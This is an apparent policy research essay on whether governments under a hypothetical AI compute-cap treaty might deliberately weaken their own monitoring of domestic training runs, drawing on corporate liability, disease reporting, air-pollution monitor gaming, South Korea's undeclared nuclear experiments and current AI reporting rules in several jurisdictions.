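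Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that holding companies liable for their employees' crimes can discourage them from monitoring employees. Monitoring deters some crimes, but it also produces evidence of the others, which prosecutors may obtain. Suppose, with invented figures, that employees of a company that doesn't monitor them commit ten crimes, prosecutors detect 10% of them, and the fine is 100 per crime. The company expects to pay 100. If monitoring cuts the number of crimes to six but raises the detection rate to 30%, the company expects to pay 180 plus the cost of monitoring, so it is better off not monitoring even though monitoring reduces crime.

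Arlen's argument requires only that looking for violations makes punishment more likely. It doesn't depend on a gap between K and N, because the companies she describes are liable whether or not they knew about the crime. The model above leaves out this effect because it assumes the government can stop every violation in time. But Country A's company passes the cap on day 25, so an inspector who arrives on day 60 finds a breach that has already happened. If the government reports it and suffers a penalty of 10, the expected result of monitoring and reporting drops to −2 − 0.3 × 10 = −5, which is no better than monitoring and saying nothing. N would then have to exceed about 67 for monitoring to be better than ignorance.

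*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of effort by companies. Preventive measures, such as financial controls, make a crime harder or less profitable without changing the chance that the authorities detect it. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, increase the chance that wrongdoers are punished. Strict liability gives a company a reason to take preventive measures, but it can discourage policing. If the same is true of states, a government that prefers ignorance would probably pass bans fairly readily but be much more reluctant to create reporting duties or hire inspectors. This pattern would be stronger evidence of such a preference than a small budget alone, although a government that simply dislikes bureaucracy might show it too.

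Arlen and Kraakman consider the most widely applicable remedy to be a high penalty that is reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Even a company that did all three would pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. The United States adopted a version of this in its 1991 sentencing guidelines for companies, but Arlen and Kraakman found that neither the guidelines nor state laws keeping environmental audits confidential created the right incentives.

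The comparison between states and companies is weakened by the fact that a prosecutor can search a company's offices and a court can fine it, whereas no authority can reliably do either to a state. The penalties in an AI treaty would be less certain than criminal fines, so a state would have less to lose from being caught and less need to take precautions against it.

### Countries that look less hard for disease

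Public health offers a closer parallel, because there governments do the reporting and other governments impose the penalties. In 1991, Peru reported a cholera outbreak. Neighbouring countries immediately banned Peruvian food, and Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity. A health ministry elsewhere might reasonably conclude that it is better off not detecting outbreaks.

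*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007, working draft) models this formally. A country decides how much to spend on surveillance, and more spending makes it more likely to detect an outbreak. If it detects one, it chooses whether to tell the World Health Organization (WHO). A report brings medical help, which makes an epidemic less likely, but it also leads trading partners to impose sanctions to keep the disease out.

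A country that finds an outbreak reports it only if the resulting help is worth more than the harm from sanctions. Suppose an epidemic would do 100 units of harm and medical help would cut its probability from 50% to 20%. The help is then worth 30. If sanctions do 25 units of harm, the country gains 5 by reporting, so it reports. But it chose its surveillance budget earlier, when an outbreak was only a possibility. If the chance of an outbreak was 10%, perfect surveillance was worth at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, compared with 3 without sanctions. Sanctions can therefore discourage a country from looking for outbreaks even when they do not discourage it from reporting what it finds.

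Better detection technology does not necessarily make a government more willing to look. Malani and Laxminarayan found that more accurate tests can lead a country to invest less in its own disease surveillance, because trading partners respond more strongly to a positive result they trust and become less suspicious of a country that reports nothing. By the same logic, if every government trusted Country A's inspectors completely, a report of a violation would be sure to bring consequences, while the absence of a report would reassure everyone.

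The published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan 2011), concentrates on the decision to report. More encouragingly, it also shows that countries have more reason to disclose outbreaks when partners impose sanctions for fear of undetected ones, because a country already harmed by suspicion loses less by confirming it. In the model of Country A, such sanctions would work like a higher N, since they make ignorance more harmful to the country.

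Overseeing AI companies differs from disease surveillance in two ways. An epidemic hurts the country where it starts, so a health ministry has a reason to look for it that Country A's government may lack. Malani and Laxminarayan acknowledge that a country able to control an outbreak by itself would do some surveillance even if it never meant to report anything. The second difference is that WHO cannot impose penalties, and One Health Trust (2011), a public health research organisation, noted that countries face none for failing to report. A treaty with inspections and sanctions could do better. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, used meningitis reports from 54 African countries to test whether governments behave as the theory predicts, but only for the part about reporting, which is easier to observe than a decision not to look.

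### Ignorance that nobody plans

The sociologist Linsey McGoey has developed a broader idea, strategic ignorance, in which people and organisations use not knowing as a resource, for instance to deny liability after a crisis. Small decisions can together keep a government ignorant even if nobody set out to do so. An official in Country A may leave a question out of a form because the answer would create work, and her manager may prefer short forms. A minister may learn from a lawyer that a written report would trigger a duty to act, and ask for an oral briefing on general trends instead.

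This is probably a better description of how ministries work than a model with a single decision-maker, but it is harder to test, because almost any gap in a government's knowledge benefits somebody. The idea is most useful where a government could easily have learned something and chose not to, as Country A did when it turned down help with inspections.

### How the word "discovers" rewards ignorance

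Treaty wording can create the gap between K and N. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a party must report and halt an illegal run only after it "discovers" the run.

The clause, Article IV(2)(g), covers discovery "through the Party's own verification efforts or otherwise". Country A therefore could not ignore a whistleblower's letter just because its own inspectors had not found the run. But the clause does not require any verification efforts, so a government with four inspectors might never trigger the duties that one with 40 would trigger regularly.

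A party that reports a run also risks penalties. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require the party to accept more monitoring or give up AI hardware, and it can call for sanctions. The draft does not provide for milder treatment of a party that reported the run itself. Arlen's companies are in a similar position, because their own investigations supply the evidence against them.

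Under other parts of the draft, a government can commit a breach without knowing it. For example, the duty to report larger runs in advance covers companies' runs and applies whether or not the party knows about them. Country A would have broken this duty by the time its company's run began, so N in the model is above zero. But a government that discovered the run and kept quiet would commit a further, deliberate breach, so K would still be larger.

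The treaty is stricter about research than about training. Each party must monitor certain kinds of AI research on its territory, and must create or empower a domestic agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields. It does not require an equivalent agency for finding illegal training runs. Extending the agency's remit to training would be a small change to the text. So would replacing "discovers" with "discovers or should have discovered", though the parties would then have to agree on what a state should have discovered.

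Scher and colleagues worry that a country could "purposefully undermine" the gathering of its own AI chips into declared sites. Their main concern is a secret state project using undeclared chips. A government could also undermine this work without any project of its own, by setting a deadline for companies to declare their chips and never asking distributors for the sales records that would show which companies had ignored it.

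### Why a government might watch anyway

However, a government may have good reasons to know what AI companies are doing. In their notes on Article X, which covers intelligence gathering, Scher and colleagues use this argument to explain why the article "stops short of imposing an obligation to surveil". They considered it unprecedented to give an international body its own intelligence service on the necessary scale. They also thought it unnecessary, because superintelligence would be such a grave security threat that all parties already have strong incentives to watch anyone who could build it.

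This argument is about intelligence on any actor, including foreign rivals, rather than about domestic inspectors. But if it is right, it should apply to them too. A government that feared a rival's model would presumably not want a private company in its own country to build an equally dangerous one unsupervised.

Adding this fear to the model changes the result even if the government believes that a violation would do it only somewhat more harm than good. Let H be the harm the state expects from an uninterrupted violation. Not monitoring then yields 0.3 × (10 − H − 4), which is worse than −2 once H exceeds about 12.7. At H = 100, not monitoring yields about −28, and the government would pay for inspectors even without a treaty.

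Scher and colleagues expect states to adopt an agreement like theirs only when concern about AI is widespread, and a government that shares this concern would want to know what its AI companies are doing. This argument is persuasive for the states that lead the negotiations. It is weaker for the others, because Scher and colleagues also expect some reluctant states to join under the influence of the United States and China. The draft uses access to AI chips and, if necessary, the threat of sanctions to encourage them. Joining to keep a supply of chips does not show that a government is concerned about AI.

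A low cap also weakens the argument from fear. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improve. A single run just above the cap may therefore be fairly harmless, even though many such runs together would be dangerous. A government deciding whether to look for one such run would assign it a small H. A more cautious cap puts more violations in this range.

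### Wanting the technology, and having spies

A government that wants advanced AI for itself has another reason to monitor AI companies. It can collect taxes on a model it doesn't know about, but it can't give that model to its army, so part of the gain B is available only if it knows about the model. If 6 of the 10 points came from military or intelligence use, not monitoring would yield 0.3 × (4 − 4) = 0. The government would no longer profit from violations, but 0 is still better than −2.

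If the government valued the model much more highly, it would prefer to know. With a gain of 35 for a government that knows and 10 for one that does not, monitoring and allowing the violation yields −2 + 0.3 × (35 − 20) = 2.5, compared with 1.8 from ignorance. But this government would monitor in order to use the illegal model, and it would lie to the verifier. The argument that states will watch their companies is correct in this case, but it gives the other parties little reassurance, since their only benefit is that a government that lies may leave evidence.

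Intelligence services make ignorance harder to maintain. A service tracking foreign spies or chip smugglers might come across an illegal training run that nobody asked it to find. International law treats all of a state's organs as one state, so what the service learned could count as the state's knowledge even if the AI office never heard about it. Large powers with extensive services would struggle to stay ignorant about a major developer. But a smaller state may have no service able to recognise a training run, and laws in many democracies restrict spying on domestic companies. A service that learns of a run can also decide not to tell the ministry responsible for the treaty, so most of the government would be sincerely surprised if the run came to light.

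Governments have the most reason to monitor a famous developer in a major power, especially one that trains near the frontier and interests the military. They have the most reason to stay ignorant about a mid-sized company that rents chips in a country that joined the treaty reluctantly, where the government expects tax revenue from the company and no particular danger. Country A's company, with its 11,700 chips and a model that most officials would consider ordinary, is closer to the second case. The same government can also do both. For example, it might follow its leading AI laboratory closely, out of fear or ambition, but require nothing of the cloud providers whose customers could train an illegal model on rented chips.

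## Have governments been shown to weaken their own monitoring on purpose?

Some local governments appear to have weakened their own monitoring on purpose. Economists studying air pollution in the United States and China have found official monitors that are located away from dirty places, stop recording on dirty days or report less pollution than there is. There is much less evidence about national governments. In the best-known case, South Korea's government said in 2004 that scientists had enriched uranium without its knowledge, and the inspectors' report did not establish whether that was true.

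Air pollution suits this kind of research because satellites can measure it without the government's help. Researchers can then compare official records with the satellite measurements.

### Monitors in the cleaner parts of a county

Under the US Clean Air Act, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on outdoor pollution, but state and local agencies run the monitors used to determine whether each county meets them. If a county fails, the state must write a plan to clean it up, and local factories may have to install expensive equipment. If the failure continues, the area can lose federal highway money. A state therefore answers to a higher authority for pollution that comes largely from companies and drivers, and it collects the evidence itself. Country A would be in a similar position under a compute cap.

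Corbett Grainger, Andrew Schreiber and Wonjun Chang used satellite measurements to study where regulators put their air monitors. Resources' *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act's Land-Based Air Monitoring Network* reports that some monitors appear to stand in places with less pollution than the rest of the county, for example upwind of a major source. *Corbett A. Grainger*, a note from the research network CESifo on Grainger's later work with Schreiber, adds that regulators tend to choose relatively clean sites when federal oversight is limited. If regulators chose clean sites by accident, they would presumably do so just as often under close supervision.

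The vast majority of US counties have one air pollution monitor or none, according to Sullivan and Krupnick's *Using Satellite Data to Fill the Gaps* (2018), so the choice of where to put a monitor can determine the result for a whole county.

The siting evidence does little to establish motive, as Resources acknowledges. Zou (2021) points out in *Unwatched Pollution* that regulators usually put monitors where many people live. The homes in a county may well be upwind of its factories. The satellite figures are also uncertain. Undark's *States May Seek to Hide Air Pollution From EPA, Experts Suggest* (2022) quotes a description of them as "informed guesses".

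### Monitors that stop before bad days

In September 2013, two of the three lanes from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge were closed for five days, in what turned out to be political retaliation. A state-run air pollution monitor in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, a period that included the resulting traffic jams. It was the monitor's longest gap since the state had installed it a decade earlier. The EPA attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction.

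Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether this monitor tended to stop when officials expected bad air. Local agencies issue pollution alerts, often a day ahead, when they forecast unhealthy air. Across 21 alerts, the share of scheduled days on which the monitor recorded data fell from its usual 88% to about 59% on the day of the alert and the day before. Mu and colleagues then moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these trials produced an average change over the week around each alert as large as the real one.

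They repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, using data from 2004 to 2015. About 159 monitors (11.7%) changed their recording around alerts by more than chance would usually explain. About 68 would be expected by chance alone, and most of the excess came from monitors that recorded less. These monitors were clustered in certain places. In the Phoenix area, for instance, 23 of the 86 monitors showed the pattern, while Chicago had very few such cases despite having many monitors.

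An agency can benefit from these gaps because the EPA ignores missing days, and a monitor can typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter. If a quarter has 80 days with 14 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre and 10 days with 30, the average is 15.8, above the annual limit of 15 that applied during the study. If the monitor misses the 10 bad days, the average is 14, and the agency has used less than half of its allowance for missed readings.

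When Mu and colleagues showed their results to EPA officials, the officials suggested that local agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The alert test can't rule this out, because a forecast of bad air would also prompt maintenance. But a monitor serviced in advance should be working again by the day of the alert, which is when the Jersey City monitor was most likely to be off. Maintenance also does not readily explain why a monitor in a county that had violated federal standards was 64% more likely to show the pattern than one elsewhere in the same state. Among the violating counties, the pattern was concentrated where cutting pollution is expensive. These findings make deliberate shutdowns the better explanation for the monitors as a group, though they do not prove it for any one monitor.

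The EPA officials generally worried less about gaming by state and local agencies than about gaming by companies that measure their own emissions. An international verifier that regards governments as its partners could easily think the same way. The EPA is stricter with power plants in its acid rain programme. If a plant records less than 90% of its sulphur dioxide data, the EPA can fill the gaps with the highest reading from the previous 720 hours, so the plant gains nothing by switching off its monitor.

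### Cleaner air every sixth day

Monitoring can also be weak for an honest reason, such as cost, and still invite abuse. Hundreds of American sites measure particles only every sixth day. In 1993 the EPA estimated that this cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement. The EPA publishes the schedule in advance. Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekends and weekdays.

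Hardly anything except the monitoring schedule follows a six-day cycle, so the gap in pollution between scheduled monitoring days and other days is unlikely to be a coincidence. The gap disappeared when a site closed, and Zou found none near sites that monitored every day. He also found none near 800 monitors that kept the six-day schedule but measured other pollutants, which had no legal limit to enforce. After a month in which a county's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, the gap was more than 7%.

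It is less clear who was responsible. Zou argues that factories are unlikely to have coordinated this on their own, because they typically don't have ready access to the previous month's readings and the EPA judges the county, not the factory. Local agencies have the readings and bear some of the penalties. Zou also found that local governments themselves were 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on monitored days than on unmonitored ones.

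However, this affected only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, which seems far too few to account for the whole gap. Companies probably contributed. Gaps were larger in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which can shift production between days because they run at only about 60% of capacity. *Disguised Pollution* points out that polluters have their own reason to do this, since emission controls cost money to run as well as to install. Zou could not observe whether officials had asked companies to cut back.

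In this case, the EPA had allowed less frequent monitoring to save money, partly because states complained about the cost. Local governments did not create the weakness in order to exploit it. Doubling the frequency to every third day reduced the gap to less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant.

### Chinese cities lose control of their instruments

Chinese cities used to report their own air quality to the central government, which began to automate the monitoring stations in 2014. Automation started on different days in different cities, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after each change. Reported pollution rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The air cannot have become that much dirtier overnight in city after city,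 so the cities had been reporting about a quarter less pollution than the automated stations would have shown.

In their working paper, Greenstone and colleagues also found more under-reporting in poorer and more polluted cities. Poorer cities may have lacked good equipment or trained staff, while officials in more polluted cities may have had something to hide. Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions, not consistently low readings.

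But an official who alters a reading has usually seen the true one, so this kind of under-reporting is more like a government learning of an illegal training run and lying about it than one arranging not to know. The shutdowns in American counties are closer to the second case, because there were no readings to hide on the missing days.

Automation did not end the problem. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that local governments responded by concentrating their efforts near the monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2%. The central government also transferred control of monitoring stations from local governments to outside firms it had selected. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments then began giving these firms other work. The probability that a monitoring firm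 won a contract from the government it monitored rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%.

A firm might win more business because it was already working in the city and officials knew it, but that would not explain the readings. After such contracts, reported fine-particle levels fell by 6%, while *Strategic Capture of Monitors* found no change in satellite measurements. The effect also came from places where local officials had a promotion to gain. This is some of the strongest evidence of intent in the research on air pollution, because the governments had to act to weaken the monitoring, and did so after losing direct control.

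### South Korea's undeclared experiments

Nuclear safeguards provide a case that involves a sovereign state. Under a 1975 agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, South Korea must declare its nuclear material and what it does with it. On 23 August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. It said the government had discovered this in June. The scientists worked at the government's Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI).

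The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that the scientists had produced only 200 milligrams of enriched uranium but had enriched some of it to 77%, far above the level most power reactors use. Other scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982, and KAERI had made about 154 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal in the 1980s. South Korean authorities said all these experiments had taken place without the government's knowledge or authorisation.

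Some facts support this claim. The experiments were small, and South Korea itself reported the laser enrichment, saying that only KAERI's president had authorised it. He told reporters that the scientists had "no ambition beyond science", according to POGO's *Tensions Build as South Korea's Nuclear Research is Made Public* (2004).

Other facts are awkward for the government. The IAEA asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003. South Korea refused both times and still maintained that its laser programme used no nuclear material. In the plutonium case, IAEA inspectors found suspicious particles in 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment until March 2004. Its official inventory of May 1982 listed the fuel assembly as still in the reactor, although scientists were already dissolving it.

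None of this proves that ministers knew. The visits were voluntary because South Korea had not yet brought into force the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access. Officials may also have been repeating what KAERI told them. Even then, they had been warned and had turned down an offer of an outside inspection. Country A similarly refused help with inspections.

South Korea had a duty to report the material, so its failure to do so was a breach whether or not the government knew about it. The IAEA therefore did not need to decide what the government knew. Its report recorded the claim of ignorance without accepting or rejecting it, and said the IAEA would look further into who had authorised the laser experiments. The report called the failures "a matter of serious concern".

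On 26 November 2004, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents its member states, closed its discussion of South Korea's experiments with a statement by its chair. The chair repeated the concern but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004). The chair also welcomed South Korea's cooperation and announced no penalty. The Japan Times Weekly's *South Korea* (2004) called this "relatively mild criticism". Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argued that the South Korean government had deceived the IAEA and went unpunished, while Iran faced an indefinite investigation for similar conduct.

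Claiming ignorance may not have helped. The Board's statement did not mention the claim, and the small quantities and the cooperation would probably have led to mild treatment anyway.

South Korea's government already had legal authority to inspect nuclear facilities, and in January 1997 it approved accounting and control plans for 25 of them, according to *National Inspection System Republic Korea* (1997). But the technical centre that supported the national safeguards system was part of KAERI, so it was poorly placed to catch KAERI's own president. The government moved the centre out of KAERI in late 2004, and in 2006 it founded the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control as a separate body. A state can meet the IAEA's requirement to keep a national accounting system and still leave its most important laboratory to monitor itself.

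The government said that it learned of the laser experiments in June 2004, four months after the Additional Protocol had entered into force and while its first, broader declaration was due. If it really had not known before, the timing also suggests that officials had not asked the relevant questions until the new duty to declare gave them a reason to.

### Telling deliberate weakness from other causes

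A government may have weak monitoring for reasons other than a wish not to know about violations. For example, it may be saving money, oppose regulation on principle, have left the matter to its regions, or lack the people to do the work.

A single case can fit several of these motives. According to Bergquist's *Controlling the Regulators*, North Carolina's environmental agency cut its staff by two-thirds between 2011 and 2014 because of budget cuts. An accident then released coal ash from a site belonging to the power company Duke, and many people argued that stricter requirements could have prevented it. Legislators who wanted a smaller budget, who thought the agency harassed businesses, or who preferred not to learn about coal ash would all have voted for the same cuts.

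Leaving oversight to regions is not suspicious in itself either. Howard Chang and colleagues studied when American states took over federal programmes on water pollution and hazardous waste. States that wanted more environmental protection took over sooner, which suggests they wanted the power to be stricter.

Three things help distinguish the explanations: when the weakness appeared, whether it affects only certain fields, and how the government responds to free help.

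| Explanation | Timing | Selectivity | Response to free help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish not to know | Follows a warning, or precedes an expected violation | Weak only where findings would bring outside penalties | Refuses, or accepts and obstructs |
| Saving money | Follows the budget | Similar cuts to other inspectorates | Accepts |
| Opposition to regulation | Follows a change of government | Cuts rules as well as inspections, in many industries | Often refuses |
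| Powers left to regions | Long-standing | Follows the constitution, not the risk of penalties | Varies by region |
| Lack of capacity | Long-standing | Weak in most technical fields | Accepts, if it has staff to use it |

The timing and selectivity of the American shutdowns are consistent with a wish not to know, since the monitors stopped when agencies expected bad air, and mainly in counties at risk of penalties. South Korea's refusal of visits counts against its government on the third test. But each test can mislead. For example, a government that opposes regulation on principle may refuse foreign inspectors for the same reason it dismissed its own, so a refusal is informative mainly when the government regulates other industries normally.

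A state's refusal of free help with monitoring its AI companies can be evidence that its monitoring is weak on purpose. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 states monitor AI companies poorly, 20 of them on purpose. If 15 of those 20 refuse free help, and so do 8 of the other 80, then 15 of the 23 refusals (65%) come from states that want to stay ignorant. A refusal therefore raises the probability that a state's weak monitoring is deliberate from 20% to 65%, which might justify a challenge inspection but is well short of proof. Refusals would also become less informative once states knew that others were counting them, because a government that wanted to stay ignorant could accept the help and then deliberately lose the inspectors' paperwork.

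In Country A's case, the timing of the refusal would be the most useful evidence. If the government turned down help with inspections before any local company owned many chips, the refusal might have been routine. If it did so a month after a local company announced plans for a much larger model, a wish not to know would be a more likely reason. The government would also struggle to blame a general lack of money or skill if it kept a well-staffed inspectorate for banks.

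### From counties to sovereign states

Like treaty parties, American counties and Chinese cities monitor private activity on behalf of a higher body, gain from that activity, and lose if the monitoring turns up a violation. But the bodies above them are much more powerful than any treaty organisation. The EPA can invalidate a state's data, and Beijing can replace a city's instruments and decide which officials to promote. No international verifier could do any of this to Country A without its consent.

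It is unclear whether sovereign states would cheat more or less than counties. A state has more freedom to weaken its own monitoring, and outsiders have fewer ways to notice, but weaker penalties would give it less reason to cheat. County officials may breathe the air they fail to measure, which suggests that some harm at home does not always make officials want to monitor it. But the harm from fine particles is gradual and hard to trace, and a government that expected an AI model to cause a catastrophe might behave quite differently.

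South Korea is a better match because it is sovereign, but it is only one case, and it concerned a government institute, not a private company. The statistical methods that work for air pollution need many repeated decisions. Mu and colleagues could compare 21 alerts with thousands of random dates. Country A decides how many inspectors to hire perhaps once a year, and a treaty might produce only a few known violations.

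There appears to be no comparable study of AI. No treaty cap on training is in force, so governments have had no such violations to overlook. Researchers would also lack the independent measurements that the best air pollution studies rely on. Satellites can detect haze over a county whose monitor is off, but they can't show what the chips in a data centre are computing.

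## How much can governments see of AI training on their territory today?

Governments learn about training runs mainly from the companies that carry them out, and reporting rules vary widely. As of December 2026, the European Union requires reports at a lower level of compute than the other main jurisdictions, the United States has state laws but no federal one, and the United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). Most of these rules would not require Country A's company to tell anyone about its run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 11,700 chips.

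### The American federal rule of 2023

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including how they protected the models from theft and what their safety tests found. Companies also had to report any data centre able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) states that, until then, governments had learned about the most advanced models only when a company announced one or chose to give advance notice.

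The order relied on companies to report honestly. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, it lacked practical means of enforcement such as random inspections. The order also called on cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models, but not to do the same for American customers.

Even this rule would not have covered a run like Country A's, which used less than half of 10^26 FLOP. Country A's 11,700 chips could in theory perform about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or 12% of the reporting threshold for data centres. The order targeted the very largest developers, and Belfield expected governments could concentrate on five to ten companies worldwide.

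President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House said the order's requirements were burdensome and would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership in AI. The repeal looks like opposition to regulation, since it followed a change of president and there was no treaty cap whose violation the government might have wanted to overlook. The administration has kept to the same reasoning. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

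On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for its controls by the end of January 2027. An independent committee of its board should then review its compliance.

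None of these milestones involves telling the government what a company is training. Companies will hire the auditors, and the board committees are their own. The government has also put its director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the force's task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead. The force could in principle also give the government another source of information.

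### What American states will know

Three US states have passed laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

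New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives officials somewhat more information. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a total that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register through a portal that the state opened on 10 November 2026. Every three months, they must also send a new state office, DIGIT, a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

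These summaries could tell officials about a model that the company has not released. However, a developer doesn't have to tell New York that it is starting a training run, and the public report on a new model is due only when the company deploys it. A run could therefore legally last for months before a state official heard about it.

The state is still building up its enforcement staff. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company large enough to have to register, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to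 register.

Information that New York collects does not automatically reach the federal government or other states, such as California. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. The rule that a state's organs count as one also covers regional governments, so if DIGIT received evidence of an illegal training run, other parties to a treaty could argue that the United States knew about it, even if no federal official had seen the evidence.

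### The European Union

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Country A's run exceeds, is a tenth of the American one. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. Because companies plan large runs in advance, the Commission could hear of a model well before training ends.

The Commission can also add a model to the list itself if it finds that a company failed to notify it. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, evaluating models and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom dealt with the largest models. That is few compared with the industry but far more than the four in Country A.

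The AI Act's main weakness for treaty purposes is that it regulates models placed on the European market, wherever they are trained, so the Commission could know more about some training runs in Texas than about some in France. A developer that trains in Texas and sells in Paris must notify the Commission, but one that trains in France for purely internal use may not have to, because the act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The stated reason for this exemption is to support innovation and protect the freedom of science.

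Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the national authorities that supervise parts of the EU AI Act. This matters less for general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises. But a compute treaty would probably bind France as well as, or instead of, the EU, and the French government could say that a company had notified the Commission but not the ministry in Paris. That excuse would be hard to sustain once the model appeared on the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish.

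### China

China regulates AI through rules for particular uses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference with Chinese and foreign contributors, lists rules on generative AI services, the labelling of AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and AI agents.

Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the most relevant here, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion. A product that only uses a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler local registration. The rules do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

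In China, whether a developer must file a model with regulators depends on who will use it, not on how much compute is used to train it. Regulators may therefore examine a small chatbot closely before its launch and receive no information about a much larger training run for internal use. The rules' stated aim is to give equal weight to development and security, and their requirements deal largely with content and public services, so the gap need not mean that the authorities wanted to avoid learning about training. Belfield noted in 2024 that a draft of a general Chinese AI law would have tied regulatory scrutiny to compute.

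The Chinese government can probably learn much more than companies have to file, for example through the state-owned telecommunications companies that run many large data centres. Smuggled chips are harder to assess. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. These chips would be missing from the manufacturers' records of Chinese sales, but the smuggling mainly evades American export controls, so the buyers have more reason to hide the chips from Washington than from Beijing.

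### The United Kingdom and Malaysia

The United Kingdom has no statute requiring developers to report training runs. Its AI Security Institute, a government body with many technical staff, tests models by agreement with the companies that make them. The institute's first trends report, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference. The institute may understand these models better than most regulators would, but it cannot demand access to them. It knows least about companies that have no reason to approach it, such as an obscure firm renting chips. In January 2025, the government adopted an action plan that described Britain's light regulation as an advantage over stricter countries.

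Malaysia has become a major host of data centres, many of them foreign-owned. In July 2025, its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or move through the country high-performance AI chips of American origin. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or suspect that the chips will be misused. The ministry said it was closing a gap while it considered whether to add the chips to its list of controlled goods.

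The Malaysian rule covers chips that leave the country, so a company that installs 11,700 of them in Johor and trains a model there does not need the permit. The rule also relies on exporters to report what they "know or suspect", which gives them an incentive to ask their customers few questions, because they then have less to suspect and report. A treaty might give governments the same incentive not to ask.

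| Jurisdiction | Who must report | When | Would Country A's company have to report its run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Nobody, since January 2025 | – | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | At release, plus quarterly risk summaries from the largest | No |
| European Union | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that reach the EU market | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to | Yes, if it plans to sell the model there |
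| China | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Before launch | Only if it offers the model to the public |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, by statute | – | No |
| Malaysia | Exporters of American AI chips | Before shipment | No |

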